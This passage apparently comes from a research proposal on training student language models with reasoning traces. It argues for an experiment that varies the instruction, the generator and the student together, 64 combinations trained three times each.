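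Few studies vary the instruction, the generator and the student together. Yang and colleagues varied generators and students but not instructions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the strategy, which an instruction could request, but used only one student. Only a study that varies all three can show whether the best instruction for writing traces changes with the student or only with the generator.

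Four instructions, four generators and four students would make 64 combinations. Training each combination three times would take 192 runs, not many more than the 165 that Yang and colleagues did. Every dataset would need the same questions and the same number of traces, so that differences in yield did not affect the comparison. Adding a dataset that pools all four instructions, and training every student with rewards at the end, would test fitting and variety on the same models.
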